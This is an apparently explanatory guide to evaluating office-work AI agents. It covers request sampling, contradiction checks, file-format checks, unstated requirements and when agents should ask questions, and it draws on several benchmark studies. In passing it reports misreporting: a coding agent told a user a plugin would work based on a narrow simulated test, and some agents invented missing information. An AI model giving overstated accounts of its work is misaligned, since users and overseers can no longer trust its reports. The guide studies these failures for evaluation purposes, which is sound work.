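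Next, the firm has to decide what counts as one request. A partner may ask for a market report on Monday, add a question on Tuesday and reject the draft on Thursday. DuMateBench counts messages that refine the same goal as one request and combines them into a single instruction. This gives the agent a complete brief, but the brief may include things that the analyst had to work out. The firm could instead add a later message to the instruction if the partner changed their mind, and to the grading criteria if the partner complained about something that a competent analyst should have known. *ARE-bench* (2026), which builds tasks from researchers' sessions with agents, searches the logs for such rejections and requests to redo work.

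The firm then makes a fixed list of the requests that could enter the test. Say the log for the last quarter has 1,200 entries. The firm removes 240 that are duplicates, need someone to attend a meeting, or involve files it may not send to a model provider. It sorts the remaining 960 by type of work and draws ten at random from each type, because a proportional draw of 40 would include only two tender reviews, too few to learn anything about them. Afterwards it corrects for the rarer types being overrepresented. *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, used a similar procedure to choose which of its agents' outputs people should check. It fixed a list of 1,440 outputs and drew 240, with equal numbers for each type of output and level of difficulty.

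With invented results for one agent, the firm's test might look like this:

| Type of request | Number in the list | Share | Tasks drawn | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying contact lists and data | 480 | 50% | 10 | 9 |
| Spreadsheet analysis | 288 | 30% | 10 | 8 |
| Market report | 144 | 15% | 10 | 5 |
| Tender review | 48 | 5% | 10 | 4 |

The agent passed 26 of the 40 tasks, or 65%. But the rare types are overrepresented in the sample, so the firm should weight each pass rate by that type's share of the list:

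0.50 × 90% + 0.30 × 80% + 0.15 × 50% + 0.05 × 40% = 78.5%

The estimate for the firm's requests is therefore 78.5%, although ten tasks per type give only a rough idea of each rate. This estimate gives every request equal weight, whether the work takes an analyst ten minutes or two days. To estimate the share of working time instead, the firm would weight each request by the hours it takes, and market reports would probably count for much more.

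After drawing a sample of requests, the firm has to rebuild each task as it stood when the partner sent the request. ARE-bench does this by restoring the workspace to that point in the session. The folder should contain what the analyst could see, including the irrelevant files, but not the finished report or later emails that reveal the answer.

Some requests will be impossible to rebuild. *RealClawBench* (2026), which makes tasks from developers' sessions with an agent, keeps only sessions with a recoverable purpose, restorable files, a result that a program can check and content that is safe to publish. *K-Bench* (2026) points out that such filtering changes the mix of tasks. It keeps scientists' requests as they are and leaves all the difficulty to the judges who grade the results. The firm can replace an unusable request with the next one in the random order and record the reason. If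 it mostly discards vague requests, its 78.5% applies only to clear ones.

The firm should keep a record of the whole procedure. *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026), a comparison of software that chooses between models, reports for each benchmark how many tasks were eligible, how many it selected and how, and what it excluded. It also gives the seed, a number that lets anyone repeat the same random draw. For WebArena, the researchers cut 812 tasks to 367 because they hosted only two of the websites, then took the first 100 in order. Readers can therefore tell that these 100 aren't a random sample of WebArena.

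The firm can also use such a record to update its estimate without running new tests. If market reports rise to 30% of requests next quarter and tidying jobs fall to 35%, the same pass rates give an estimate of 72.5%. The firm needs new tasks only when the work within a type changes, or when partners start asking for something that isn't on the list.

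## Checking a document for contradictions between its parts

The investment firm in the sampling example has to decide whether each market report passes. If it checks a report section by section with a rubric, it can miss a contradiction between two figures that each look reasonable on their own.

AlphaEval gives the example of a document that put the total market at $50 billion in the executive summary and $80 billion in the market analysis. Lu and colleagues also mention an obtainable market larger than the serviceable market that contains it. Someone who read only one of the conflicting figures would see nothing wrong. An investor copying the total market size into a memo could write either $50 billion or $80 billion, depending on which section they used.

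### How contradictions arise and why graders miss them

An agent may write a long report in pieces and draw on several sources. Estimates of a market's size often differ because they cover different years, countries or products, so an agent could take $50 billion from one source and $80 billion from another without misreading either. Lu and colleagues think models lack a mechanism for keeping a long document coherent, though they didn't test this explanation. *ReportLogic* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning in research reports, describes a report on social classes in China that put 45% of the population in one class and about 25% in four others. The shares of all the classes added up to more than 100%. The paper attributes this to models often producing numbers as separate fragments, each reasonable on its own, without reconciling them.

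People also write documents that contradict themselves. *Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text* (2026) notes that different teams write and revise a company's financial disclosures, using different data and following different reporting cycles. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025) collects inconsistencies that peer reviewers noticed in scientific papers, most often between a figure and the text or within a figure. A firm would have to check some of its employees' reports in the same way to find out whether an agent is worse than they are at avoiding contradictions.

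Corrections are another common cause of contradictions. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 11 projects reconstructed from real professional work, including audits, legal drafting and interior design. Each project has 6 to 21 subtasks, and the agent builds on its own earlier files. Almost two-thirds of the input files arrive after the project has started, so the agent often has to revise work it has finished.

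In a due diligence project, new feedback corrected a payment from 48.4 million yuan to 42.5 million. The agent running GLM 5.2 put the new amount in the workbook's change note but left the old one in the spending schedule, where the calculations still used it. In an audit, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in the summary that nobody had verified whether the records were complete, but its detailed workpaper still described the sample as complete. Gemini 3.8 Flash noted in a closing memo that some data had arrived but listed the same data as missing in the task register, so the recipient might have looked for something they already had. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recorded a client's wish to replace a dressing table with a chest of drawers but kept the dressing table as a current decision.

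The agents had the right information and had written it down somewhere, so a grader who checked only whether the deliverable mentioned the corrected payment would have given GLM 5.2 full marks. In the audit project, all seven agents met the four criteria for responding to the reviewers' comments. Only four agents carried the changes through to the other affected files, and only one made the changes traceable across files.

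A rubric can catch contradictions if some of its criteria require the grader to compare one part of the work with another. The criteria Lu and colleagues list for the market report don't mention agreement between sections. A judge might notice a contradiction while assessing accuracy, but could also accept $50 billion in one section and $80 billion in another as plausible estimates. Liu and colleagues wrote 313 criteria for agreement between files, about 7% of their total. One requires the report and workbook to use the same assumptions, units and totals.

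All seven agents scored 11 to 19 points lower on the finished project than on their subtasks. Contradictions explain only part of the gap, because the final score also covers the quality of each file and whether the recipient has everything needed to continue.

### Whether programs are any different

Software developers get more help finding contradictions than office workers do. In many programming languages, if one file defines a function with three inputs and another file supplies only two, the compiler, which translates the code into a form the computer can run, stops with an error. Running tests exposes other mismatches. A word processor will open and print a report whose summary contradicts its tables.

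But a program can contradict its own description and still run. In *Opti-Agent-Bench*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) had agents solve business planning problems by writing a mathematical model, code to solve it and a report on the results. They warn that the code may leave out a constraint that the model includes. For example, if the model limits drivers to eight hours a day and the code doesn't, the code still gives the right answer when no driver in the test data needs more than six hours. The report may also contain numbers left over from an earlier version of the code.

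The five AI models in this study were better at making their code match their mathematical models than at getting the mathematical models right. Claude Sonnet 4, which had the highest overall score, averaged about 1.65 out of 5 for the correctness of its mathematical models. These AI models are old, but the result shows why agreement between files is weak evidence that their content is correct.

Coding agents' accounts of their own work can be wrong in a similar way. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tested whether a plugin would start, using a simulated client instead of the real one. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, which was a broader claim than the test supported. The plugin hung the next time the user tried it.

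The contrast between code and prose therefore holds only for relationships that a computer can check. Spreadsheets fall between the two, since formulas update totals when their inputs change but don't update totals that someone typed into a paragraph. A company can prevent some contradictions by linking each repeated figure in its reports to a single workbook cell. But that wouldn't have helped with GLM 5.2's spending schedule, because the cell that fed the calculations contained the old payment.

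### Errors that leave no contradiction

Sometimes one wrong input affects every part of a document in the same way, so the parts still agree with each other, as with the wrong first day in AlphaEval's clinical trial tasks.

Suppose a patient has the first dose on 5 March, and further visits are due every 21 days, give or take three. An agent that counts from the screening visit on 26 February will schedule the next two visits for 19 March and 9 April instead of 26 March and 16 April. Both are a week early, outside the permitted window, but they are still 21 days apart, so comparing the dates with each other won't reveal the error. Someone has to check the starting date against the patient's record.

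If a grader marks every date in a schedule separately, one wrong starting date looks like many errors. The grader can correct the starting date and recalculate the schedule to see whether the agent made any other errors. If all the later dates are then right, having a person confirm the starting date would probably prevent the problem. The original schedule still fails because a clinic couldn't use any of its dates.

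Agents sometimes repair their own early mistakes. In a DeliverBench fraud investigation, Claude Opus 5 did not submit a workbook of transactions and scored zero on that subtask. It detected the missing file during the next subtask and rebuilt it, with 3,327 rows. Its final score of 84.1 was the highest for that project. If Liu and colleagues had supplied a correct workbook before each new step, they wouldn't have seen whether the agent could recover.

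Correct numbers in the wrong cells can be just as hard to notice. Lu and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads two companies' revenues correctly, $50 million and $30 million, but swaps them in its table. The total is still $80 million, so adding up the column doesn't reveal the mistake. They put the share of misplaced figures at about 5% in tasks with fewer than 20 data points and about 25% in tasks with more than 100.

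The rates are rough and may not apply to every agent. Only three AlphaEval tasks involve extracting figures from annual reports, and some agents running in Codex got nearly perfect scores on that kind of work. A company can measure the rate for its own tables by comparing cells, including their row and column labels, with the source. If 25% of entries are wrong, a random sample of ten will include at least one error about 94% of the time (1 − 0.75^10). If only 5% are wrong, the same size sample will include an error about 40% of the time, so an important table may need a full check.

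### A procedure for finding contradictions

Suppose an agent has written a market report and a workbook for a start-up that sells software to dental practices. It first assumed that 240,000 practices could each spend $10,000 a year, for a total market of $2.4 billion. The client then corrected the number of practices to 190,000, and the agent revised its work.

The checker begins by listing every stated quantity with its unit, date and place. Part of the list might look like this:

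| | Place | As written | Year | In $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Executive summary | Total market: $1.9 billion | 2026 | 1.9 |
| B | Table in the market section | Total market: 2,400 ($ million) | 2026 | 2.4 |
| C | Competitor section | Total market: $2.4 billion | 2026 | 2.4 |
| D | Workbook | Total market: 2,400,000 ($ thousand) | 2026 | 2.4 |
| E | Text of the market section | Serviceable market: $2.1 billion | 2026 | 2.1 |
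| F | Technology section | Total market: $3.0 billion | 2030 | 3.0 |

The next step is to compare repeated statements of the same quantity. A, B, C and D all give the total market in 2026, so there are six pairs to compare. A conflicts with B, C and D. The other three pairs agree once the figures are in the same unit.

F doesn't contradict any of them, because it is a forecast for 2030. *TVIR* (2026), which covers reports that combine text and images, defines statements as contradictory if they "cannot all be true at the same time" and the report doesn't explain the difference. Two sample sizes, for instance, may both be right if one refers to a subgroup. The checker should also note what each figure in the list covers, to avoid false alarms.

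Three of the four statements give $2.4 billion, but that doesn't make it the right figure. The comparison shows only that something is wrong.

The checker then looks for figures that exceed a limit set by another figure, and for parts that don't add up to their total. The serviceable market is part of the total market, so it can't be larger. At $2.1 billion, it fits within the old total of $2.4 billion but exceeds the new total of $1.9 billion. Comparing repeated figures would not have revealed this contradiction, since the serviceable market appears only once. If table B also divides the total into $1,000 million for Europe, $900 million for North America and $500 million for Asia, these add up to the old total and need updating too.

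Finally, the checker traces each change through all the files. The client's correction gives 190,000 × $10,000 = $1.9 billion, so A is right and B, C and D are out of date. The checker can search every file for the old values in all their forms, such as 2.4, 2,400, 2,400,000 and 240,000, and then look for other figures that depend on them, such as the obtainable market. Laban and colleagues found that models can damage a document while editing it, so the checker should repeat the comparisons after the agent makes the changes.

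If the client had never corrected the number of practices, all four statements would have been $2.4 billion, and all six pairs would have agreed. Liu and colleagues also note that several files can repeat the same unsupported value. So the checker should trace at least one statement of every important figure to its source.

Comparing figures by hand is manageable in a short report, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of figures. A document with 2,000 figures has 1,999,000 pairs. Companies and their auditors have long spent considerable time on such checks. *Towards automating Numerical Consistency Checks in Financial Reports* (2022) describes software that matches figures in the text and tables of German financial documents, then compares them after allowing for scale.

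*Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking* (Pang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 20% of the numerical facts in disclosure documents appear more than once. In the mining company BHP's 2024 annual report, for example, net assets of $49,120 million appear in three tables. The paper's system matches figures by meaning, because a search for equal numbers would miss contradictory ones. One language model converts each figure and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for figures with similar meanings. The system keeps only pairs with similar embeddings, and a larger model decides which of them refer to the same fact. A simple rule can then compare the values.

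The matching step scored about 90% on F1, a measure that combines the share of true matches found with the share of reported matches that are correct. It took 41 seconds per document on four graphics cards. The system compares only tables, so it would miss a conflict between a table and the executive summary. Pang and colleagues mention that an earlier tool, AutoCheck, cut auditing hours by 52% to 68% even though it made more mistakes.

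### Consistency scores and false alarms

Some benchmarks score consistency, but they measure different things. In DeliverBench, the agents' average scores for agreement between files ranged from 50.9 to 73.0 out of 100. A language model did the grading. Experts agreed with 95% of its judgements on these criteria, but Liu and colleagues checked this for only one agent on three projects. A consistent set of files may still be hard to use. Claude Opus 5 scored 100 for agreement between files in the fraud investigation but only 60 for the package as a whole, partly because it didn't make clear what had to happen before the report could go out.

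*MM-ReportBench* (2026) scores whether a report's text and charts agree with each other and with the source tables. A sentence about a chart gets half credit if it describes the main trend correctly but has a minor error in a number or label. Half credit may be reasonable for comparing models, but an investor who needs the number would have to count the sentence as wrong.

The most favourable result for automatic checking comes from Dasgupta and Shankar (2025), who tested a prototype on 50 business documents of five to seven pages. They report consistency scores of 99% for AI agents and 92% for human reviewers. This is weak evidence, partly because they describe the 99% as a share of documents, which would be 49.5 of the 50. Their system also reviews each section separately, and they don't explain how it would find a contradiction between sections. They acknowledge that it sometimes flags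 too many mistakes and may perform differently in real use.

False alarms matter because someone has to investigate each one. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) includes tests of GPT-4o on documents with and without a contradiction. Depending on the setup, the model identified 77% to 88% of the contradictory documents but also flagged 28% to 30% of the consistent ones. Suppose ten out of 100 reports contain a contradiction. A checker that catches 79% of them and wrongly flags 30% of the others would raise about eight correct alarms and 27 false ones. Newer models would probably do better, but false alarms will still outnumber correct ones if contradictions are rare enough.

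Results also depend on how closely the two passages resemble each other. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests a system that compares new passages with a company's stored documents. When passages contained several claims instead of one, the system still found about 84% of the contradictions, but the share of false alarms among its warnings rose from 8% to 18%. In a test on PDF documents, seven of the 173 items it sent for review were false alarms, but most of the harmless pairs in that test were nearly identical, which makes them easier to recognise.

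Real contradictions in independently written passages were harder to detect. The system's language model identified 75% of the explicit ones and 54% of those that required reasoning. The full system would have caught only about 60% overall, because its first step discards pairs that don't look similar enough. Contradictions in a market report may be of this harder kind, since an agent can describe the same market in different words in each section.

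If software changes a document without review, a false alarm can introduce a new error. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an AI research system that blanks any number in a table that it can't trace to a measured value. In one paper, it blanked 0.0002 in a table but left the same figure in the text, which made the paper inconsistent. A bug in how the system read thousands separators also turned correct numbers such as 13,365,000 into 13,---,000. It damaged 24 values in one document before the researchers fixed it. If the system had only marked the numbers for review, the table would have stayed intact and a person could have dismissed the false alarms.

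## Checking that a file can be used as delivered

An accurate, consistent market report can still be hard to use, for instance if the investor wants to rework the figures but receives a picture of a table. Lu and colleagues call format compliance failures the most production-specific of their six failure types, because reasonable analyses scored poorly when the next user or program couldn't use the file.

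They give no count or case study, so it's unclear who couldn't use the files. In their hiring task, the agent must write the chosen candidates' IDs as a Python list in a particular answer file. The grading script might give no credit to an agent that named the right six people in a paragraph, although a recruiter could easily read that paragraph. Low scores of this kind could therefore come from unusable files or from rigid grading.

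Format compliance is easier to test when split into parts:

| Part | How to check it | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| File name and place | Look for every requested file in the requested folder | The agent saves four of five files |
| File type | Open each file in the recipient's program | A PDF arrives, but a colleague needs to edit the text |
| Fields and their order | Compare the headings with the specification | A column has a new name |
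| Formulas or fixed values | Change an input and see whether the results change | Someone has typed in an average, which no longer follows its data |
| Charts | Open the data behind the chart | The chart is a picture that nobody can update |
| House template | Compare styles, fonts and footers with the template | Headings are bold text instead of the template's heading style |
| Content that should stay the same | Compare the file with the original | A hidden worksheet has become visible |

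Some of these faults don't show on the page. Bold text can look just like a heading, but Word will normally leave it out of an automatic table of contents.

### A payroll file that fails on import

Suppose a company's payroll program imports a plain text table with three columns and dates in the form year-month-day. An agent prepares the file for April:

| | Required | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Headings | EmployeeID, PayDate, NetPay | EmployeeID, PayDate, Net salary |
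| Employee 00417 | 00417, 2026-04-03, 2315.40 | 00417, 03/04/2026, 2315.40 |
| Employee 00562 | 00562, 2026-04-30, 1980.00 | 00562, 30/04/2026, 1980.00 |

A grader who compares the amounts with the company's records finds no errors, and the total is right too. But the import stops, because the file has no column called NetPay.

Someone can fix the heading in seconds, but the dates are more dangerous. A strict program would reject both, but one that also accepts American dates would reject only 30/04/2026, since there is no thirtieth month. It would read 03/04/2026 as 4 March instead of 3 April and record that payment in the wrong month without warning. This can happen with eleven dates in every month, the first to the twelfth except the one where the day and month numbers match. A trial with payments only at the end of the month would never reveal these misreadings.

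The company can find both faults by importing the file into a test copy of the payroll program and comparing the stored records with the source. Checking that the import finishes without an error message isn't enough.

### The right form depends on the recipient

Strict rules about a file's form make sense when payroll software will import it. *HARNESS²* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs a task with several versions of an agent's scaffold and has a language model choose which output to deliver. The model's instructions treat extra columns, renamed headings and reordered fields as faults, even if they would help a human reader, because an import program may "key on exact names and positions". They also reject a formula where the task asked for a value. This rule is practical because a program that reads a spreadsheet without recalculating it may find no number stored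 for a new formula.

The same preference would ruin a financial model, because an investor who wants to see what happens if growth falls from 8% to 5% needs formulas that recalculate everything else. If a request just says "add the 2027 revenue", either form could be right, and the grader has to know what the recipient will do with the file.

A file that suits a benchmark's grader may not suit a client. In one of Xu and colleagues' cases, an arbitration task from a legal benchmark, the agent recorded its edits with Word's tracked changes, so anyone who read the file as plain text saw only the new wording. The system then had the agent mark the deletions and insertions in the text itself, and the score rose from 44.4 to 94.5. A lawyer who wanted to accept or reject each edit with a click would probably have preferred the tracked changes.

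A company can avoid this problem by naming the recipient of each file in its test. If a manager has to review the payroll before a program imports it, the agent can produce one file for the manager and another for the program.

### Exam tasks in Word, Excel and PowerPoint

*Mind the Gap* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on whether agents can produce a file in a specified form. It uses 200 practical tasks from China's National Computer Rank Examination, which more than 110 million people have taken. In one task, the agent turns a plain Word document into a brochure with a header image, heading styles and mail-merge labels. A program checks the properties of the finished file against the exam's marking scheme. One criterion, for instance, awards 0.8 points out of 100 if a certain phrase is in a certain font.

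The benchmark, OfficeEval, has 7,118 such criteria. Text and formatting account for 39% of them, and formulas and data for only 2.4%, so it measures form much more than analysis.

| System | Average score | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, single attempt | 36.2% | 56.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, single attempt | 36.6% | 61.5% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 53.0% | 98.0% |
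| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 68.8% | 99.0% |

In the single attempts, the model wrote a program to edit the file but couldn't run it. The agents could run their code, correct it and control the Office programs directly. Translating the tasks into English made little difference to the two models' single attempts, so the Chinese instructions weren't the main difficulty.

Solutions that exam candidates had shared online scored 95.5% on average. This shows that the marking program gives good work a high score, but not how well people do in the exam. The models date from June or earlier, and the latest ones may do much better, since they score almost perfectly on simpler tests of operating office software.

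Codex lost nearly a third of the points even though its code almost always ran. Lv and colleagues attribute 97% of its losses, excluding crashes, to details of Office itself. The agent created the right object but chose the wrong style name, colour, unit or animation setting. Claude made this kind of mistake in one of its single attempts, when it built a footer by hand although the task called for one of Word's built-in footers. The 97% figure may be too high, because Lv and colleagues inferred most of the causes from the marking program's output.

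Partial-credit scores like these don't show how many of the files an office could use. A brochure loses points for a wrong shade of blue but is usually still usable. A payroll file with a single wrong heading would lose few points, even though that error can stop the import.

### Changing what was asked and nothing else

When an agent edits an existing file, most of the content should stay as it was. *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) presents OfficeEditBench, a benchmark built around this requirement. Each of its 170 tasks specifies what must change and what must not.

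In one task, the agent corrects California's electricity total for January 2024 from 20,705,477 to 20,075,477 megawatt-hours. It has to update a workbook, a chart in a slide deck and the related conclusions, without changing the raw records or the figures for other states and months.

Wu and Wu tested Codex and two Chinese products, WorkBuddy and Doubao. An output passes only if it meets every requirement:

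| Product | Easy: 50 edits to one file | Medium: 70 business edits, some across files | Hard: 50 edits across three files |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBuddy | 86% | 53% | 0% |
| Doubao | 58% | 50% | 0% |
| Codex | 84% | 63% | 0% |

On the hard tasks, the products returned complete sets of valid files 92% to 100% of the time, but none passed. Every output missed at least one required change, so unwanted changes weren't the only reason for the failures. Average partial scores were between 44 and 51 out of 100, so many of the files were partly right.

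A company that checks only the requested changes can miss other errors in the file. Codex made the right change in all 50 easy tasks but failed eight of them, each time because a hidden worksheet had become visible. On the medium tasks, WorkBuddy made every required change in 45 cases but failed eight of those for other reasons. Codex made every required change in 49 medium tasks and failed five of those. Across these three groups, 10% to 18% of the outputs with correct requested changes broke another requirement.

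A hidden worksheet that becomes visible is harmless if it holds the options for a drop-down menu, but not if it holds salaries. In another task, WorkBuddy calculated the right figures, but its operator reported that it had replaced an AVERAGE formula with a fixed number, which would not update when the data changed. WorkBuddy also changed a deadline to 30 days after acceptance, as requested, but dropped the existing condition about a compliant invoice.

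Some of the benchmark's rejections are doubtful. Codex once put the exact figure, 20.075477 million megawatt-hours, in a chart, and the checking program failed it because the reference answer was rounded to 20.0755 million. Wu and Wu haven't had people independently review the verdicts, so some of the failed files may be acceptable. They also caution against ranking the three products, because the rules for retries and for choosing which output to score differed among them.

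A company can do a similar check on its own files by listing every difference between the original and the edited version, and marking each as requested, a necessary consequence of the request, or neither. The list should cover text, values, formulas, formatting and hidden content. Comparing the raw file data would produce many false alarms, because saving a document can change internal labels without changing anything a reader sees. WorkBuddy's operator blamed such relabelling for five failures on Word files.

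### How format faults compare with wrong content

*EvoCowork*, published in October 2026, gives an idea of how common different faults are. Its 240 tasks are divided equally among presentations, documents, spreadsheets and jobs that need several kinds of file. Programs check the files' content, structure and formulas, and whether the files are consistent with each other. A language model also judges the appearance of some files. The researchers tested two models in four scaffolds each. The best combination, GLM 5.3 in Claude Code, scored 42.25 out of 100 overall and 30.62 on the jobs that need several kinds of file.

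| Fault | Share of tasks, best combination | Range across all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts or calculations | 56% | 15–56% |
| Invalid structure, such as a table or chart that isn't editable | 15% | 5–22% |
| Missing or empty file | 12% | 10–56% |
| Poor visual layout | 10% | 3–16% |
| Unrequested change to protected content | 3% | 0–6% |

A task can have several faults. The combinations with the fewest wrong facts also failed to deliver a file more than half the time, so there was less to check. Changes to protected content may look rare because many of the tasks create new files, where there is less to protect than in Wu and Wu's edits.

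These results qualify Lu and colleagues' claim by showing that format faults are common but wrong content is much more common. A file can also have one problem without the other. For example, one agent made an editable table for a slide about Nvidia's results but gave the gross margin as 64.0% instead of 64.6%.

A buyer also needs to know how much a benchmark deducts for format faults. In a check of seven spreadsheet tasks in *EvoCowork*, files with fixed numbers in place of the required formulas still earned 75% to 79% of the credit. A financial model that no longer calculates could therefore get a respectable score unless the company makes working formulas a condition of passing. In 15 of the 60 spreadsheet tasks, even an empty output folder earned some credit.

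### What templates and validators can fix

Format errors matter less when a company can give the agent a template and run a validator, a program that checks the file before anyone receives it. These measures would address much of the payroll example. A template with the headings already filled in would probably have prevented the renamed column, and a simple rule would have caught the dates. A validator can also confirm that every file exists and opens, that certain cells contain formulas, that a chart has data behind it and that hidden worksheets are still hidden. The agent can then correct the file.

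Programs of this kind seem to help. Xu and colleagues' system added components to the scaffold of Gemini 3.5 Flash, including scripts for repetitive extraction, conversion and checking. The model scored 83.4 on the office tasks in *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* with all the components and 76.0 without the scripts. Removing the additional written instructions lowered the score by only 0.3 points. However, the scripts did more than check formats, so better form does not account for all of the difference.

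Other problems are harder to handle automatically. A validator can check only what someone has specified, and a company may not have written down that its investors need live formulas. A validator can reject 03/04/2026, but a program can't reliably convert it to the date the agent meant without looking it up in the source. Software can also list every difference between two versions of a file, but it can't easily determine which ones the request justified. In the California task, changing a chart that the workbook's owner never mentioned might be an error or a required update.

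Automatic correction can also cause damage. On 23 of OfficeEval's 200 tasks, Codex scored lower than the same model did in a single attempt, sometimes because later changes corrupted a document that had been fine. In *EvoCowork*, another system revised an agent's scaffold and added a check for whether the agent had finished. The check crashed in 31 of 120 attempts. On a task about shipping and tax, the original scaffold had produced all five files, but the revised one saved none.

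A company should therefore test a validator before relying on it. Wu and Wu tested theirs on correct solutions to all 50 easy tasks, the unedited files, and files with the right edit plus an unrelated change. It accepted all the correct solutions and rejected all the others. The files with an unrelated change averaged 90 out of 100 on the partial score, so a company that set its pass mark at 90 would have accepted many of them.

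Coding skill helps with format up to a point. When an agent creates an Office file by running code, a crash may leave no file. On OfficeEval, the agents had almost no crashes and scored 16 to 33 points higher than the single attempts, though part of that gain came from better tools. GPT-5.5's PowerPoint score rose from 23% to 67%, probably in part because Codex could use PowerPoint settings that the standard Python library lacks. But Claude's Word score stayed at about 42%. An agent that can fix a crash may still not know which style or page setting the document needs.

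Coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench test whether an agent leaves other things intact, and Wu and Wu cite this as a precedent for their own checks. But a codebase often comes with tests that define what must keep working, and a workbook usually doesn't, so someone has to list the formulas, hidden sheets and conditions that an edit must preserve. If the company updates the workbook every month, it can reuse the list until the design changes.

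## Testing unstated requirements, impossible requests and unfounded claims

Most requests leave out constraints that people in the trade take for granted, such as keeping a workbook's hidden sheets hidden. Other requests ask for something that can't be done, and the agent should then explain why. An agent that misses an unstated constraint or attempts an impossible task, then confidently delivers a file that looks complete, can do more harm than one that plainly fails.

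### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Some of the agents that Lu and colleagues tested broke unstated purchasing rules and also misread technical terms that a buyer would know, for instance by confusing a board's continuous rating with its peak rating.

Agents also tended to optimise components one by one. Suppose one board costs $1,000 but needs a $400 cooling unit, and another costs $1,100 and needs none. An agent that picks the cheaper board spends $1,400 in total, 27% more than necessary. Lu and colleagues report an average overrun of 26% compared with the best joint solution. This differs from missing a hidden rule, because total cost is an explicit criterion in the request.

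Advice can be incomplete even when every statement in it is correct. Surge AI gives an example from DAYJOB: Tax, a benchmark it made. A client moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. To exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax, she must have lived there for two of the five years before the sale. Both dates qualify, but she would lose the exclusion if the sale slipped past August 2027. OpenAI's Astra left out this deadline in all five attempts, and Anthropic's Opus included it in all five. Surge AI chose this example, so it doesn't show how often either model makes such omissions. In another Surge AI example, Opus told a separating couple, without checking, that they weren't legally married.

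A company can write similar criteria by asking its experts what they would have told the client unprompted. It should also deduct points for irrelevant warnings, or an agent could score well by listing everything that might go wrong.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle incomplete requests. They wrote each of 48 tasks in one complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, context or constraints were vague or missing. When the constraints were unclear, agents' completion rate fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but the share of runs that obeyed the constraints fell by 73 points. Unclear goals lowered completion by 57 points. A company would notice unfinished work at once, but it could easily overlook broken constraints because the work looks finished.

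Part of the 73-point fall was unavoidable because, in some versions, the researchers removed a rule altogether and still graded against it. A new employee might have broken that rule too. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) used only constraints that an agent could discover by exploring its surroundings. Even so, the best of 16 models passed 48.3% of the 205 scenarios.

Testing an agent on an unstated rule, like giving it a vague request, is fair only if the agent can find the missing information in the files or would know it from the trade. For example, the company might buy only from suppliers on an approved list, which is in the same folder as the catalogue. The company can run the task twice, once with the rule in the request and once without. An agent that fails both times probably can't apply the rule, while one that fails only when the request omits the rule probably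 didn't look for it.

### Choosing six of 24 applicants

Some requirements are hard to put into words. In one of AlphaEval's hiring tasks, the agent reads 24 CVs for an internship at a start-up accelerator and chooses exactly six people to interview. One criterion, an earlier internship of more than three months, is easy to check, but another, "passion for cutting-edge technology", is hard to define precisely.

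To compare the agent's choice with the real shortlist, Lu and colleagues use precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of the agent's picks who are on the shortlist, and recall is the share of the shortlist that the agent picked. F1 is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the shortlist also has six names, all three measures equal the number of matches divided by six. An agent that chose at random would average 1.5 matches (6 × 6/24) and an F1 of 0.25. The pass mark of 0.6 requires four matches, which a random choice would reach about 1.8% of the time.

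The best agent averaged 38.9 out of 100 on the 11 hiring tasks, and the average for all agents was 30.0. If the other tasks resemble this one, those scores would mean about 2.3 and 1.8 matches in six, barely better than chance. Agents scored two to three times higher on tasks with measurable criteria than on those that called for overall judgement. Lu and colleagues also found that agents gave the same criterion more weight for one applicant than for another.

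Low scores may also mean that the shortlist is hard to reproduce. Suppose a second recruiter reads the same CVs and matches only three of the six names. An agent with 2.3 matches would then reproduce the shortlist nearly as well as the company's own staff, and neither would reach the pass mark. The recruiters may also have known things that weren't in the CVs, such as a recommendation. If they were prejudiced, an agent that matched their choices perfectly would reproduce that prejudice. The company can't check the recruiters' choices by looking at how its interns performed, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done.

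Matching one shortlist isn't the same as choosing well, so a better test would grade the measurable criteria separately, against the CVs. For the other criteria, several recruiters could independently choose whom to interview, and the agent would lose points only for picking someone none of them chose. The company should also repeat the task with the CVs in a different order. If the agent's list changes much, it isn't applying a consistent standard.

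### When a question is the right answer

An agent can often get missing information by asking the user. In *AppWorld-UL*, Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) built 516 tasks that require the agent to ask. They started with complete tasks in simulated apps, such as shopping and email, then removed a detail or changed the situation. For instance, a user asks the agent to return "the shirt I bought last week", but the account shows several shirts. A language model plays the user and is given the missing detail. It provides the detail only in reply to a relevant question, and otherwise tells the agent to decide for itself.

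The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded in 48.6% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 78.1% when it was given all the information at the start and 12.8% when the simulated user refused to provide what was missing. Some agents didn't detect that anything was missing, while others did and made up the missing information.

Agents also often ask the wrong questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) examines 609 questions from agents that operate a computer for different kinds of user. Of these, 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated, and only 24% were about one the user had left out.

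An agent should get credit for asking when neither the files nor ordinary trade knowledge settles the point and the possible answers would lead to substantially different work. For example, a question could save a day if nothing shows whether a market report should cover Europe or the whole world. If the agent doesn't know which colour the partner prefers for charts, it should pick one. In cases between these two, it can state its assumption and carry on. It should ask before a step that is hard to reverse, such as sending a payment, even if it is fairly sure.

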